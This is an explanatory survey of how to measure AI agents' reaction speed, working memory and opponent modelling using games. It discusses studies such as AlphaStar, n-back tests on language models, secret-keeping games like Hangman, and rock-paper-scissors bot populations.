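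The dispute over AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, was more about the rate and precision of its actions than its reaction time. After it beat two professional players in matches shown in January 2019, DeepMind pointed out that it averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than the professionals, and took about 350 ms to react. Critics replied that the average hid short bursts of very fast and exact control during battles. For example, an agent could act at a rate of 1,000 actions per minute for ten seconds of fighting and 136 per minute for the next fifty seconds, and still average 280. They also objected that the program could see everything visible to its side without moving the camera.

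DeepMind changed both conditions for a later version, which played on the public ladder in 2019. It saw the game through a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. This kind of cap is stricter than a limit on the average, because an agent can't offset quiet periods with a burst of actions in a fight. The later version still reached Grandmaster, the highest league.

Whether such contests are fair depends on what they are meant to show. A program's speed is part of how well it plays if the question is whether it can beat people at the game. But matching one human average isn't enough to show that it has better strategy. To test that, a tester could lengthen the program's delay and lower its action cap in steps to find when it stops winning.

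### Pausing games for language models

Language models often take seconds to answer, so most game tests for them pause until they respond. *V-MAGE* (2025), for example, pauses its games so that differences in network delay and computing power don't affect comparisons between models.

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested models on popular games from the 1990s, both in real time and in a version that pauses, called VideoGameBench Lite. The best models completed 0.48% of the real-time version and 1.6% of Lite. This difference may come entirely from averaging over fewer games. In the real-time version, each of the two best models scored 4.8% on Kirby's Dream Land and zero on the other nine games, for an average of 0.48%. Lite has only three test games, including Kirby, so the same progress would give an average of 1.6%. Because the scores are so close to zero, the comparison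 provides little evidence about the effect of speed.

In AI GameStore, Ying and colleagues also paused the games, but once per second rather than for every action. At each pause, they asked the model for five blocks of actions, each lasting 0.2 seconds. Pausing removes the effect of computing time and network delay, but the model still can't respond to anything that happens between pauses. When the fifth block begins, the model is acting on a picture 0.8 seconds old, or 48 frames at the 60 frames per second that people saw.

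To check whether slow reactions explained the models' low scores, Ying and colleagues looked separately at games rated 2 or less out of 5 for spatial-temporal coordination. The models' average scores in these games ranged from 5.9% to 8.2% of the human median, compared with 4.7% to 8.3% across all games. The researchers conclude that cognitive weaknesses, and not only slow reactions, caused much of the gap between the models and humans.

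The result rules out speed as the only cause, since the models did badly even where timing mattered little. But it doesn't show that speed had no effect in the faster games. The slower games may demand more planning, which was another weakness, so models could lose points to planning in slow games and to reaction time in fast ones and still have the same average in both groups. Games rated 2 can also require some reactive timing. A more direct test would run the same games with a pause every 0.2 seconds and compare the scores.

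### Thinking time against score

More recent studies have let the game continue while the model thinks. *Orak* tested three models on StarCraft II. On an easy level, all three had perfect scores when the game paused while they thought. Only GPT-4o kept its perfect score in real time, even though it took 27.2 seconds per step, compared with 19.6 for GPT-4o mini. On the hard level, all three scored zero in real time.

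Even this kind of test measures the speed of the provider's computers as well as the model. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a *token clock*, which advances the game according to how much text the model generates. Shortening each step of the game from 32,000 tokens to 4,000 lowered the score of an agent that planned at length from 0.92 to 0.05. The score of an agent that always answered within the limit held steady under time pressure but fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became more complex.

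Tang and colleagues compared a token clock with paused and real-time play on 50 game and web tasks. On their token clock, a model that generates n tokens before acting causes a delay of

Δt = n / 64 seconds

so 640 tokens of reasoning cost ten seconds. The table shows the percentage of tasks that some of the models completed with low and high reasoning effort:

| Model | Clock | Low effort | High effort |
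|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Paused | 62 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Token clock | 44 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Paused | 42 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Real time | 16 | 8 |
| Kimi-K3 | Token clock | 24 | 36 |

More reasoning helped all six models in this comparison when the game was paused, but under time pressure it helped some and hurt others. In one game of Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move, then spent 12.5 seconds repeatedly checking coordinates. Knowing when to stop thinking is part of reaction speed, and it is a cognitive ability that faster hardware wouldn't provide. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) tries to train this ability directly by having agents practise with a clock that counts tokens and gradually increasing the time pressure.

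Pan and colleagues found that pausing games can reverse the ranking of two models. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per answer, while Jev, a model that only chooses among listed options, took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six games when the games paused. In real time, it averaged 1.51 out of 100, while Jev averaged 13.51. Jev's score rose to 24.19 when GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures between games and wrote instructions for it. Jev still chose every action by itself, so better decisions can raise a real-time score without extra thinking during play.

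How much a pause helps also depends on the agent's other abilities. In *LiveCraft*, Xie, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested four systems in Minecraft. Pausing raised Claude Opus 5.5's average score on the survival tasks from 30.3 to 38.4 when it played from screenshots, and from 51.2 to 81.0 when it had text descriptions and simpler commands. Trouble with seeing the game and controlling the character had apparently hidden much of the benefit of extra time. The limit on real time also hid some of it, because paused screenshot runs covered only 3 to 19 minutes of game time, compared with 23 to 107 minutes without pauses.

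Xie and colleagues also compared maps that require quick decisions, such as jumping courses, with slower exploration and puzzle maps. On the slower maps, the text descriptions and simpler commands raised the average score from 9.6 to 28.0 in real time, and pausing did not raise it further. On the fast maps, the agents averaged no more than 5 in any real-time setting. Pausing raised their score to 11.2 with the simpler commands but left it at 1.9 with screenshots, so they needed both more time and help with seeing and acting. These averages come from one run per map and only six fast maps, so their exact values are uncertain.

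## Measuring working memory

*Working memory* is the ability to hold the information a task needs and update it as the task goes on. A card player uses it to keep track of which aces have been played. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* that it also involves control, such as resisting interference from outdated information. A tester has to use an agent's mistakes to infer what it remembers.

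Long-term memory carries information from one session to the next, such as an opponent's habits. A written record is also different from working memory, because a player who looks up the aces on a score sheet doesn't have to hold them in mind. The distinction between a written record and working memory is less clear for language models, since a harness may include the whole game so far in every prompt, as in KidGym's memory tasks. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey of memory systems for AI agents, nevertheless counts the current conversation as short-term memory.

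### Load, delay, distraction and updating

In the card game Concentration, players turn over face-down cards two at a time and try to find matching pairs. A simpler version is better for testing. The game shows the agent a set of different cards, turns them face down, lets some turns pass and then names one card. The agent has one try at turning it over. The tester can make this harder in four ways:

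| Demand | What the tester changes |
|---|---|
| Load | The number of cards |
| Delay | The number of turns before the game names a card |
| Distraction | What the agent has to do during those turns, such as adding numbers |
| Updating | How often two cards visibly change places |

Testers can easily confuse the effects of delay and distraction. If they lengthen the delay by adding more sums, they also increase the distraction. A safer test keeps the number of turns fixed and compares busy turns with empty ones, during which an agent can rehearse the list and a language model may write it out again.

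When cards change places, an agent that picks a card's old position remembered the card but failed to update its position, while an agent that picks at random has probably forgotten the card.

In the control task, the cards stay face up throughout, and nothing else changes.

### Reading a capacity limit from the results

Suppose the agent remembers k of the N cards. The game names one of those with probability k/N. Otherwise the agent guesses among the N − k cards it doesn't remember. Its success rate is therefore

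k/N + (N − k)/N × 1/(N − k) = (k + 1)/N

and the tester can estimate k as N × success rate − 1. These are invented results for a factorial design that crosses load with delay:

| Cards | Face up, long delay | Face down, short delay | Face down, long delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

After a short delay, the estimate is about 4 with eight cards (8 × 0.63 − 1) and about 4 again with twelve. This agreement is the evidence for a capacity limit, because an agent that always remembered half the cards would have produced estimates of 4 and 6. The perfect score with four cards shows only that the agent remembered at least three, because it could find the fourth by elimination.

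After the long delay, the estimate falls to about 2 for both eight and twelve cards. The agent may be able to keep only two cards for that long, or it may start with four and lose each one with probability one half. Results from large sets fit both explanations, but the two-card game can distinguish them. An agent with room for two cards would always succeed. An agent that loses each card half the time would lose both in a quarter of the games and then guess, for a success rate of 1 − ¼ × ½, or 0.88. The table shows 0.88, so the agent is losing each card half the time.

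### One game, three kinds of agent

A capacity of four cards would reflect different abilities in different agents. A neural network that receives only the current picture has to hold the cards in its internal state, so the game tests storage. A language model with the full transcript still has every card in its input, so the game tests whether it can retrieve the right one. If the harness discards the transcript and provides a notepad, the game tests note-taking. The low scores on memory-heavy games in AI GameStore don't measure storage alone because, as Ying and colleagues point out, the models had a scratchpad and recent screenshots.

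*Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev et al., 2024) builds this dependence into its definitions. K is the number of past steps an agent can process at once, and ξ is the number of steps between the event it must remember and when it needs the information. A task requires short-term memory if ξ ≤ K and long-term memory if ξ > K. A transformer that can process 500 steps at once therefore uses short-term memory to recall an event from 500 steps ago, while a recurrent network, which processes one step at a time and carries a summary forward, needs long-term memory to recall an event from two steps ago. These definitions differ from those in psychology, but using them requires the tester to report both K and ξ.

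Varying the delay can hide a limit on an agent's memory. Cherepanov and colleagues tested a transformer agent in a corridor game where it has to remember an object seen at the start. With K = 14 and delays that varied from 7 to 22 steps, the agent did well, apparently as well as with K = 22. But when every delay was 22 steps, the agent with K = 14 failed.

They also compared two agents in a T-shaped maze, where a cue at the start shows which way to turn at the end. A transformer succeeded only in corridors no longer than those it had trained on. A recurrent network could handle much longer ones, but it was harder to train. With training corridors of length 300, it scored 87% and the transformer scored 100%. With training corridors of length 600 and 900, its score collapsed. A tester who used only the training lengths would have concluded that the transformer had the better long-term memory.

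### Memory benchmarks for trained game players

*Memory, Benchmark & Robots*, a 2025 proposal for robot tasks, sorts memory tests into four types: remembering objects, places, sequences, and several things at once. Most earlier benchmarks tested memory for places, usually in a maze. Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023) showed in *POPGym* why this is risky. They tested 13 kinds of network on 15 games, including Concentration and a game of repeating what appeared a fixed number of steps earlier, and used a network that couldn't remember anything as a baseline.

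This baseline had the highest score on almost all the navigation tasks. Following a wall is a good way to explore a maze and requires no memory. On a scale from −1 to 1, the best memory network averaged 0.35 over all the games, and the baseline averaged 0.07. Without the mazes, the averages were 0.33 and −0.01. In a pole-balancing game with the positions hidden, a network that received only the current reading and the number of steps so far nearly solved the easy version, although the designers had expected the game to require memory.

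Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built the on-screen control into every game. Their ten games come in pairs with the same rules, controls and picture size, but one version hides information that the other shows. They define two measures:

- observability gap = score with the information visible − score with it hidden
- memory bias = visible score with a memory component − visible score without one

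Suppose network A scores 0.70 with the information visible and 0.50 with it hidden, while network B scores 0.90 and 0.55. Researchers usually rank memory networks by their scores on the hidden version, which would put B first. But hiding the information lowers B's score by 0.35 and A's by only 0.20, so B is worse at making up for the missing information even though it is better at the game.

The memory bias measures the side effects of adding a memory component, which adds parameters and can make training harder, changing the score even when there is nothing to remember. This bias differed in size between designs, so scores on the hidden versions alone don't give a fair ranking. In two of the games, larger memory components tended to narrow the gap but worsen the bias. The gap also includes any difficulty in learning to use memory, so it describes the trained agent rather than the most its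 design could store. People averaged 0.33 out of 1 on the hidden versions, with task averages ranging from 0.00 to 0.97, so the hardest tasks are of little use for measuring human memory.

Memory Maze, which Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022) introduced in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, makes memory useful in a maze by sending the agent back to the same coloured objects again and again. An agent that remembers their places can take the shortest path, while one that doesn't has to search each time. The table shows scores as a percentage of those of an "oracle", a program that sees the whole layout:

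| Player | 3 objects | 4 objects | 5 objects | 6 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 76 | 76 | 74 | 77 |
| IMPALA | 67 | 49 | 37 | 20 |
| Dreamer | 95 | 54 | 29 | 6 |
| Dreamer, also trained to predict where the objects are | 97 | 77 | 50 | 17 |

The person, an experienced player of first-person games, kept the same share of the oracle's score at every maze size and found objects faster as each episode went on. The two trained agents fell far behind. The mazes grow from 9 × 9 to 15 × 15 squares as objects are added, which gives the agent more walls to remember and longer routes to travel, so Dreamer's results don't establish a memory capacity of three or four objects. Training Dreamer to predict the objects' positions raised its score considerably, which suggests that poor memory for places was part of the problem. Showing the same agent a map with the objects marked would be a more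 direct control.

The gap between agents and people has since narrowed. *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) reports that an agent called R2I passed the human score on the three smaller mazes, after four times as much training. The human score came from one person playing ten episodes per size.

### The n-back task and language models

In the n-back task, a player sees a stream of letters and says whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. The player must both remember the last n letters in order and update them at every step, replacing the oldest with the newest.

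In 2024, Dongyu Gong and two co-authors found that GPT-3.5 did much worse at 2-back and 3-back than at 1-back, and concluded that it could hold about three items, much like a person. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that some models were playing the wrong game. They used the same sequences of 24 letters but had models name the earlier letter as well as judging the match. This shows which position a model is looking at. The table gives the share of letters it named correctly:

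| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Qwen almost always named the letter one place back, whatever the instructions, so it was doing the 1-back task nearly perfectly. Gemma began the 2-back task correctly and drifted to 1-back about halfway through. It drifted more when Hu and Lewis filled its earlier answers with 1-back mistakes. Neither pattern looks like a model running out of capacity to remember letters, though following a rule over many turns is arguably part of working memory too.

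Llama, the best model, judged 83% of letters correctly at 8-back, 78% at 9-back and 72% at 10-back. After seeing worked examples of every easier version, it scored 90%, 90% and 85%. The unaided 10-back score is only slightly above the 67% a model would get by always answering "different", because only 8 of the 24 letters were matches. Asking models to recite the last few letters before each answer also helped, but Hu and Lewis treat those results separately because reciting turns the task into rehearsal.

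Since the letters stay in the transcript, a model that understands the task must be failing at retrieval. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, studied how this happens in 15 models with up to 14 billion parameters. He measured performance with d′, which corrects for a habit of answering "match" or "no match":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. A model that reports 84% of true matches and wrongly reports 16% of the others has a d′ of about 2, and guessing gives 0. The median fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back. At 2-back, models wrongly reported a match for 79% of *lures*, letters that matched a neighbouring position, but for only 4% of other non-matches.

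The models had the information to avoid these mistakes. A simple classifier using their internal activity could tell matches from lures almost perfectly, while the models' own answers barely distinguished them. When Gong sharpened the models' attention on particular positions, d′ rose by only about 0.05, but when Gong partly erased the identity of every letter except the one they needed, it rose by 0.60. So the other letters were interfering with the decision, and the apparent capacity limit came from confusion among letters that were all still available.

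Interference can also distort comparisons between loads or layouts. Liang and colleagues used positions on a grid instead of letters and found that models tended to do better on larger grids, although these have more positions to tell apart. On a small grid, the marker returns to recent positions more often and produces more lures. On the 3 × 3 grid, the model answered "no match" almost every time in more than half the blocks. The tester should therefore keep the rate of lures constant when changing the number of positions.

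These tests are now largely too easy for newer models. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten memory tasks, including n-back up to 3-back. The models scored close to perfectly on all ten. All nine could repeat 20 digits, while people averaged 6.88. Because the digits were still in the models' input, these scores can't show that the models stored anything.

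To make the models more like people, one version of the test removed the original text and left only a notepad with four entries, which the model had filled in itself. Scores moved much closer to human ones, but the mistakes were different. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 94% of the time, compared with 71% for people, because the notes often broke off partway through the list. The limit came from the notepad and from how well the model summarised, so this version tests note-taking.

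### Games with a secret

To test whether a language model can store something, the tester has to keep it out of the transcript. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without saying it. In separate conversations, they then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times each. If a model picks a number and answers honestly, its rates of answering "yes" across the ten numbers should add up to 1. For seven models, they added up to 0. One version of GPT-4o came close to 1, with a total of 1.09, but its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and almost 0 when the range was 1 to 40, so the first result was probably a coincidence.

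*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent with access to only the public transcript can't host a game like Hangman properly. Suppose the letters revealed so far fit both "cake" and "lane", and the player guesses K. The correct reply depends on which word the agent chose, but the transcript is the same in both cases, so the agent can't base its reply on that choice.

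They tested this by stopping games after four turns and copying the conversation. In one copy they asked the model for its word, and in the others they asked whether the word was each of five possible candidates, including the one it had revealed. The model passed if it confirmed only its own word and hadn't given it away earlier. Each figure is the percentage of 50 games:

| What the model could use | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 235B |
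|---|---|---|
| The transcript only | 12 | 12 |
| Four systems that store and look up past conversation | 6–14 | 2–8 |
| All its earlier private reasoning | 82 | 98 |
| A private notepad, used when it chose | 72 | 78 |
| A private notepad that the harness made it rewrite every turn | 98 | 100 |

The lookup systems didn't help because the secret had never been in the conversation. The last two rows show the difference between having a notepad and using it well. This difference was much larger for a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, which scored 12% when it chose when to write and 92% when the harness decided. Even when the harness decided, the same model scored only 18% playing a patient with a secret illness, a task in which it tended to give the illness away. A low score can therefore reflect poor discretion as well as poor memory.

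Consumer products still have this problem. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026), a case study of five games, describes ChatGPT hosting Bulls-and-Cows, in which a player tries to guess a secret number. ChatGPT scored guesses against a number it had never stored, and in one game it eventually said it had forgotten the number.

Even in games with a secret, the tester needs a control that gives the agent the secret. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o think of an object and answer up to 250 questions, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. When they told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings by weight, length and so on, it still contradicted itself in 145. Most of the failures therefore remained when GPT-4o no longer had to remember the object or know how it compared with the others. This suggests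 that holding the object in mind was not the main difficulty, although Huang and colleagues conclude that it was.

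## Measuring opponent modelling

*Opponent modelling* means predicting another player's behaviour and using that prediction to choose one's own moves. The other player can also be a partner. A poker player models an opponent by noticing that the opponent bluffs too often and then calling more bets. *CogniPlay* (Rautureau and Piette, 2025) describes an opponent model more broadly, as a representation of the opponent's goals, knowledge and past actions. Predictions of behaviour are easier to test, because a tester can compare them with what the opponent does next.

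### Why winning isn't enough

A strong result in Game Arena's poker doesn't prove that a model understood its opponents, because some strategies do well against everyone. Game theorists call a set of strategies an *equilibrium* if no player could do better by changing their own strategy alone. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does. In poker it even wins money from weak players, because some of their mistakes lose money against anybody.

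*Exploitative* play departs from equilibrium to take advantage of a particular opponent's habits. It can earn more, but it loses if the player misjudges the opponent, and it gives the opponent a habit to exploit in return.

To measure opponent modelling, the tester keeps the rules, the harness and the number of rounds fixed and changes only the opponent. An agent that models its opponents will adapt its play to each one and get better results by doing so.

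### A score for rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors suits this design because planning and perception hardly matter. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each move with probability 1/3, which scores 0 on average against any opponent.

Now suppose the opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. The agent's possible moves earn, on average:

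- paper: 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25
- rock: 0.25 − 0.25 = 0
- scissors: 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25

Always playing paper is therefore the best response. The agent's score is the share of the available gain that it captures:

(agent's average − equilibrium average) / (best possible average − equilibrium average)

An agent that earns 0.15 a round has captured 0.15/0.25, or 60%.

An agent that plays paper out of habit would score 100% here without modelling its opponent. The tester should therefore add two more opponents, one that favours paper and one that favours scissors, in the same proportions. Always playing paper earns 0.25, 0 and −0.25 against the three opponents, which averages 0, as does any other fixed habit.

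Luck matters a lot in short matches. Over 100 rounds, the average result has a standard error of about 0.08, a third of the available gain. Because the opponent's strategy is known, the tester can remove most of this noise by scoring each move on its expected result instead of on who won the round. Every paper then gets 0.25 points, every rock 0 and every scissors −0.25.

### Telling the agent the strategy, and changing it midway

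An agent that captures 60% of the gain may have failed to work out the opponent's strategy, or it may have worked it out and not acted on it. A control version tells the agent the strategy at the start. These are invented results for two agents:

| | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 96% |
| Agent B | 60% | 60% |

Agent A has trouble inferring the strategy. Agent B has trouble using it, so better inference wouldn't help.

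When the agent isn't told which opponent it faces, the highest achievable score is below 100%, because even perfect inference takes several rounds. A statistician who knew that the opponent was one of the three above would need about 17 rounds, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right opponent over either alternative. A simple program that makes the best use of the record of play can show how much the agent could have known at each point.

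*FAIRGAME* (2025) uses a looser form of this control, running repeated games with and without telling the agents their opponent's personality. In *Observer, Not Player* (2025), a language model watches rock-paper-scissors matches rather than playing, and forecasts the players' strategies. The researchers compare these forecasts with the true strategies.

Changing the opponent's strategy midway tests whether the agent updates its model. Suppose the opponent favours rock for 100 rounds and then favours scissors, so that the best response changes from paper to rock. An agent that counts all the opponent's past moves would take about 50 more rounds to switch, and would lose 0.25 a round until it did. An agent that counts only the last 20 moves would switch after about 7, but such a small sample can mislead it even when the opponent hasn't changed. The tester should report both how quickly the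 agent switches and how well it does during the stable periods.

### Forty-three bots from old competitions

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) tests a player against 43 programs, most of them written for two competitions in the early 2000s. Some always play rock or follow a fixed sequence, while others search earlier rounds for patterns. Each match lasts 1,000 rounds. The table shows a player's average result against all 43 programs and its average loss to the program that beats it most heavily.

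| Player | Average result | Heaviest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |
| Random (equilibrium) | 0 | 9 |
| Chinchilla 70B, a language model | 201 | 46 |
| Phasenbott | 232 | 112 |
| Iocaine Powder, winner of the first competition | 255 | 5 |
| PopRL, trained against the bots and a copy of itself | 258 | 11 |
| Greenberg, winner of the second competition | 288 | 4 |

(The random player's loss of 9 is noise.)

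No equilibrium player could average 288 points, so Greenberg must be exploiting the others. The second column shows the risk of exploiting opponents. Phasenbott earns nearly as much as Iocaine Powder but loses far more heavily to its worst opponent.

The language model's result covers only the prediction half of opponent modelling. Chinchilla predicted the opponent's next move, and the harness then played the move that beats it, so a model that could predict the opponent's move but not choose a reply would have scored just as well.

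Another problem is that an agent trained against the bots may learn to recognise particular ones. Lanctot and his co-authors trained an agent on 33 of the bots and tested it on the other ten, repeating this with 50 different splits. It averaged 120 to 130 points against the unfamiliar bots, compared with about 220 for an agent trained and tested on the full population. More than half of the score carried over, so the agent had learned something general about predicting opponents. The rest seems to have depended on having trained against the same bots.

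### Language models and people against the same bots

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with 411 people. The models and people played 300-round games against bots from the same set of 15, under rules and instructions matched as closely as possible. The researchers also calculated the expected win rates of a random player and of a player who knew the bot's strategy, which are the two ends of the scale needed for the rock-paper-scissors score.

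Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against the bots with fixed rules, mostly because they learned faster. They reached a nearly optimal win rate sooner, but people eventually reached a similar one. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the most complex of these bots. Against the next two most complex bots, the three leading models did better than chance, while people and the smaller GPT OSS 120B did not.

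GPT OSS 120B won less often as the games went on. The researchers suspect that it could not process a long history, which would be a problem with retrieval rather than opponent modelling. They could test this with a harness that gives the model a running count of how the opponent replied to each move. Memory may also have given the other models an advantage over people, who saw the result of each round but apparently had no full record to consult.

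To find out what the players were tracking, the researchers searched for short programs that predicted each player's choices. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and improves programs. The program that fitted people's choices counted how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models counted the opponent's moves separately for each preceding move, and the one for GPT-5.1 used an even larger table. The paper presents these programs as hypotheses that fit the data, not as descriptions of what happens inside the models.

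The difference between simple and conditional counts can decide a game. Suppose an opponent always plays the move that would have beaten the agent's last one. If the agent has been playing at random, the opponent's moves are also spread evenly, so a simple count of them doesn't help the agent predict the next one. But an agent that notices the rule can win every round.

All the players did worse against adaptive bots, which look for patterns in the other player's moves and counter them. To beat such a bot, an agent has to predict what move the bot will expect from it. None of the fitted programs did this. Iocaine Powder does, by working out several levels of reply to each of its predictions and choosing whichever level has worked best so far. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) reports a rock-paper-scissors program, written by a language model, that also estimates how the opponent is modelling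 it. A language model may therefore be able to write a program that models opponents better than the language model does when it plays directly.

### Identifying, predicting and responding

An agent can fail to identify the opponent's strategy, to predict the next move from it, or to choose a good reply. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested the first two steps. Seven model configurations were given a record of 100 to 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and asked which strategies the two players were following. Some strategies used fixed move frequencies, and others depended on earlier moves.

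A statistical program identified every player correctly from the same records and list of candidates, so the records contained enough information. The language models did worse, and longer records usually lowered their accuracy. Six of the seven models were significantly less accurate at identifying strategies that depended on earlier moves, but the difference for the seventh, GPT-5, was too small to be sure of.

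In a second test, four of the configurations saw the true history and predicted only the next move. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Model | All cases | Cases where it had identified the player |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.2 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5 | 82.5 | 89.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash without reasoning | 52.5 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning | 93.3 | 97.2 |

Without reasoning, DeepSeek got a third of the next moves wrong even when it had named the right strategy. In a related single-player task, models did worse when the rule depended on more past moves, even if they were told the rule. Agent B above shows the same pattern.

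Testers should check predictions after each kind of preceding move, not just in total, because an agent can match an opponent's overall move frequencies while misidentifying the strategy. In the same study, the models also had to continue the games, imitating both players. In 42% of the cases where a model had identified the wrong strategy, its imitation still matched the true player's overall frequencies to within two percentage points.

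*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 failed at the third point, choosing a reply. In the Battle of the Sexes, one player prefers football and the other prefers ballet. If both choose the same activity, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. Otherwise, both get nothing. GPT-4 played ten rounds with a partner that alternated between the two activities. It chose its own favourite every time, so it matched its partner in only half the rounds and earned 50 points, when following the partner's pattern would have earned 85.

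When asked to predict the partner's next choice, GPT-4 was right from round 5, or from round 3 if it was observing the game as an outsider. It could predict the partner's choice but wasn't using the prediction to make its own. Asking it to predict before choosing was enough to make it alternate from round 5.

GPT-4's stubbornness was a mistake here because this partner never gave in. With a partner who did, it would have earned GPT-4 10 points every round. In a further experiment with 195 people, GPT-4 coordinated more often when it had to predict first, and the people playing with it scored higher.

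The paper's other main game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, is a poor test of opponent modelling. Each player cooperates or defects, and defecting earns 10 points instead of 8 if the other player cooperates, and 5 instead of 0 if the other player defects. When GPT-4 played a partner that defected once and then always cooperated, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Akata and colleagues then told GPT-4 exactly what the partner would do, and it defected in every round, which earned it the most points. An agent could play this way whether it predicted its partner perfectly or not at all, so a useful test needs a game in which the best move depends on what the opponent does.

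GPT-4 is an old model, so these results are only weak evidence of how current models behave. However, asking for a prediction separately from a move works with any model that can answer questions.

### Decrypto

Rock-paper-scissors tests whether an agent can predict an opponent's habits, but some games also require players to consider what someone else knows. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts a board game to test *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what others know, believe and intend.

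Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4. Each turn, Alice receives a code of three different digits and gives a public hint for each digit's keyword, such as "Hollywood" for "star". Bob uses the keywords and hints to guess the code. Eve, who doesn't know the keywords, tries to guess it using the hints and codes from earlier turns. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, and they win if they last eight turns. Alice therefore needs hints that are clear to Bob but obscure to Eve.

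Lupu and his co-authors deliberately designed the game to require no arithmetic, spatial reasoning or tracking of moving objects. It still requires a good knowledge of word associations, so they added two simple programs that choose and interpret hints by measuring how similar words are. These programs did better than any language model tested when they were partnered with each other, but neither won any of ten games when a person played Alice. They had succeeded together without modelling any other player, because their word associations were alike.

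The human Alices came from ten recorded games. The researchers replaced only Bob and kept the original hints and Eve's guesses. The human teams had won 40% of these games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 17% in Bob's place and GPT-4o won 3%. The replay favours the original Bob somewhat, because Alice had chosen her hints for him and couldn't adjust them for a new partner.

The researchers also asked models playing Alice to predict Eve's guess. Eve found the code on about 52% of turns, but every model except Llama 3.1 70B expected her to find it on nearly every turn, including the first, when she has no earlier hints and a 1 in 24 chance of guessing correctly. They were reasoning as if Eve knew the keywords, and reminding them that she didn't know them made no difference.

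Accuracy alone would have hidden this error. A model that always predicts that Eve will find the code is right 52% of the time without considering her point of view. Llama's predictions were the least accurate, although it was the only model that recognised that Eve could only guess on the first turn.

Another test gave the true keywords to a model playing Eve, then asked what a second interceptor would have guessed before seeing them. Most models correctly treated the second interceptor as not knowing the keywords. None scored above 10% on a stricter version, which accepted an answer only if it matched the model's own guess from before it saw the keywords. That version seems too strict as a test of understanding others, since two sensible interceptors could easily guess different words. The models all date from 2024 and early 2025.

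### Cooperation in Melting Pot

Cooperation and opponent modelling are different abilities, although many games involve both. An agent that always helps its partners cooperates without predicting anything, while one that predicts them perfectly may use its predictions to cheat them.

Melting Pot tests cooperation and other social behaviour by keeping the game fixed and changing the other players. It has over 50 *substrates*, each a two-dimensional map with its own objects and rules. Each of its more than 250 test scenarios combines a substrate with a particular group of ready-made co-players. The agents under test join these co-players, and the score is the agents' average reward.

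Twenty-three teams took part in a contest on the platform. In the final phase, the organisers tested 26 entries on 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Most entries played each scenario 80 times, and eight weaker ones played each 20 times. The winner used hand-written rules tailored to particular substrates.

*Beyond the high score* reanalysed the results with a measurement layout for each entry, using scenarios labelled for 16 possible cooperative demands. Time pressure, choosing partners and excluding others from the group occurred in exactly the same scenarios, so the layouts could not separate their effects. The researchers removed the duplicates and the demands that were not associated with lower scores, which left seven.

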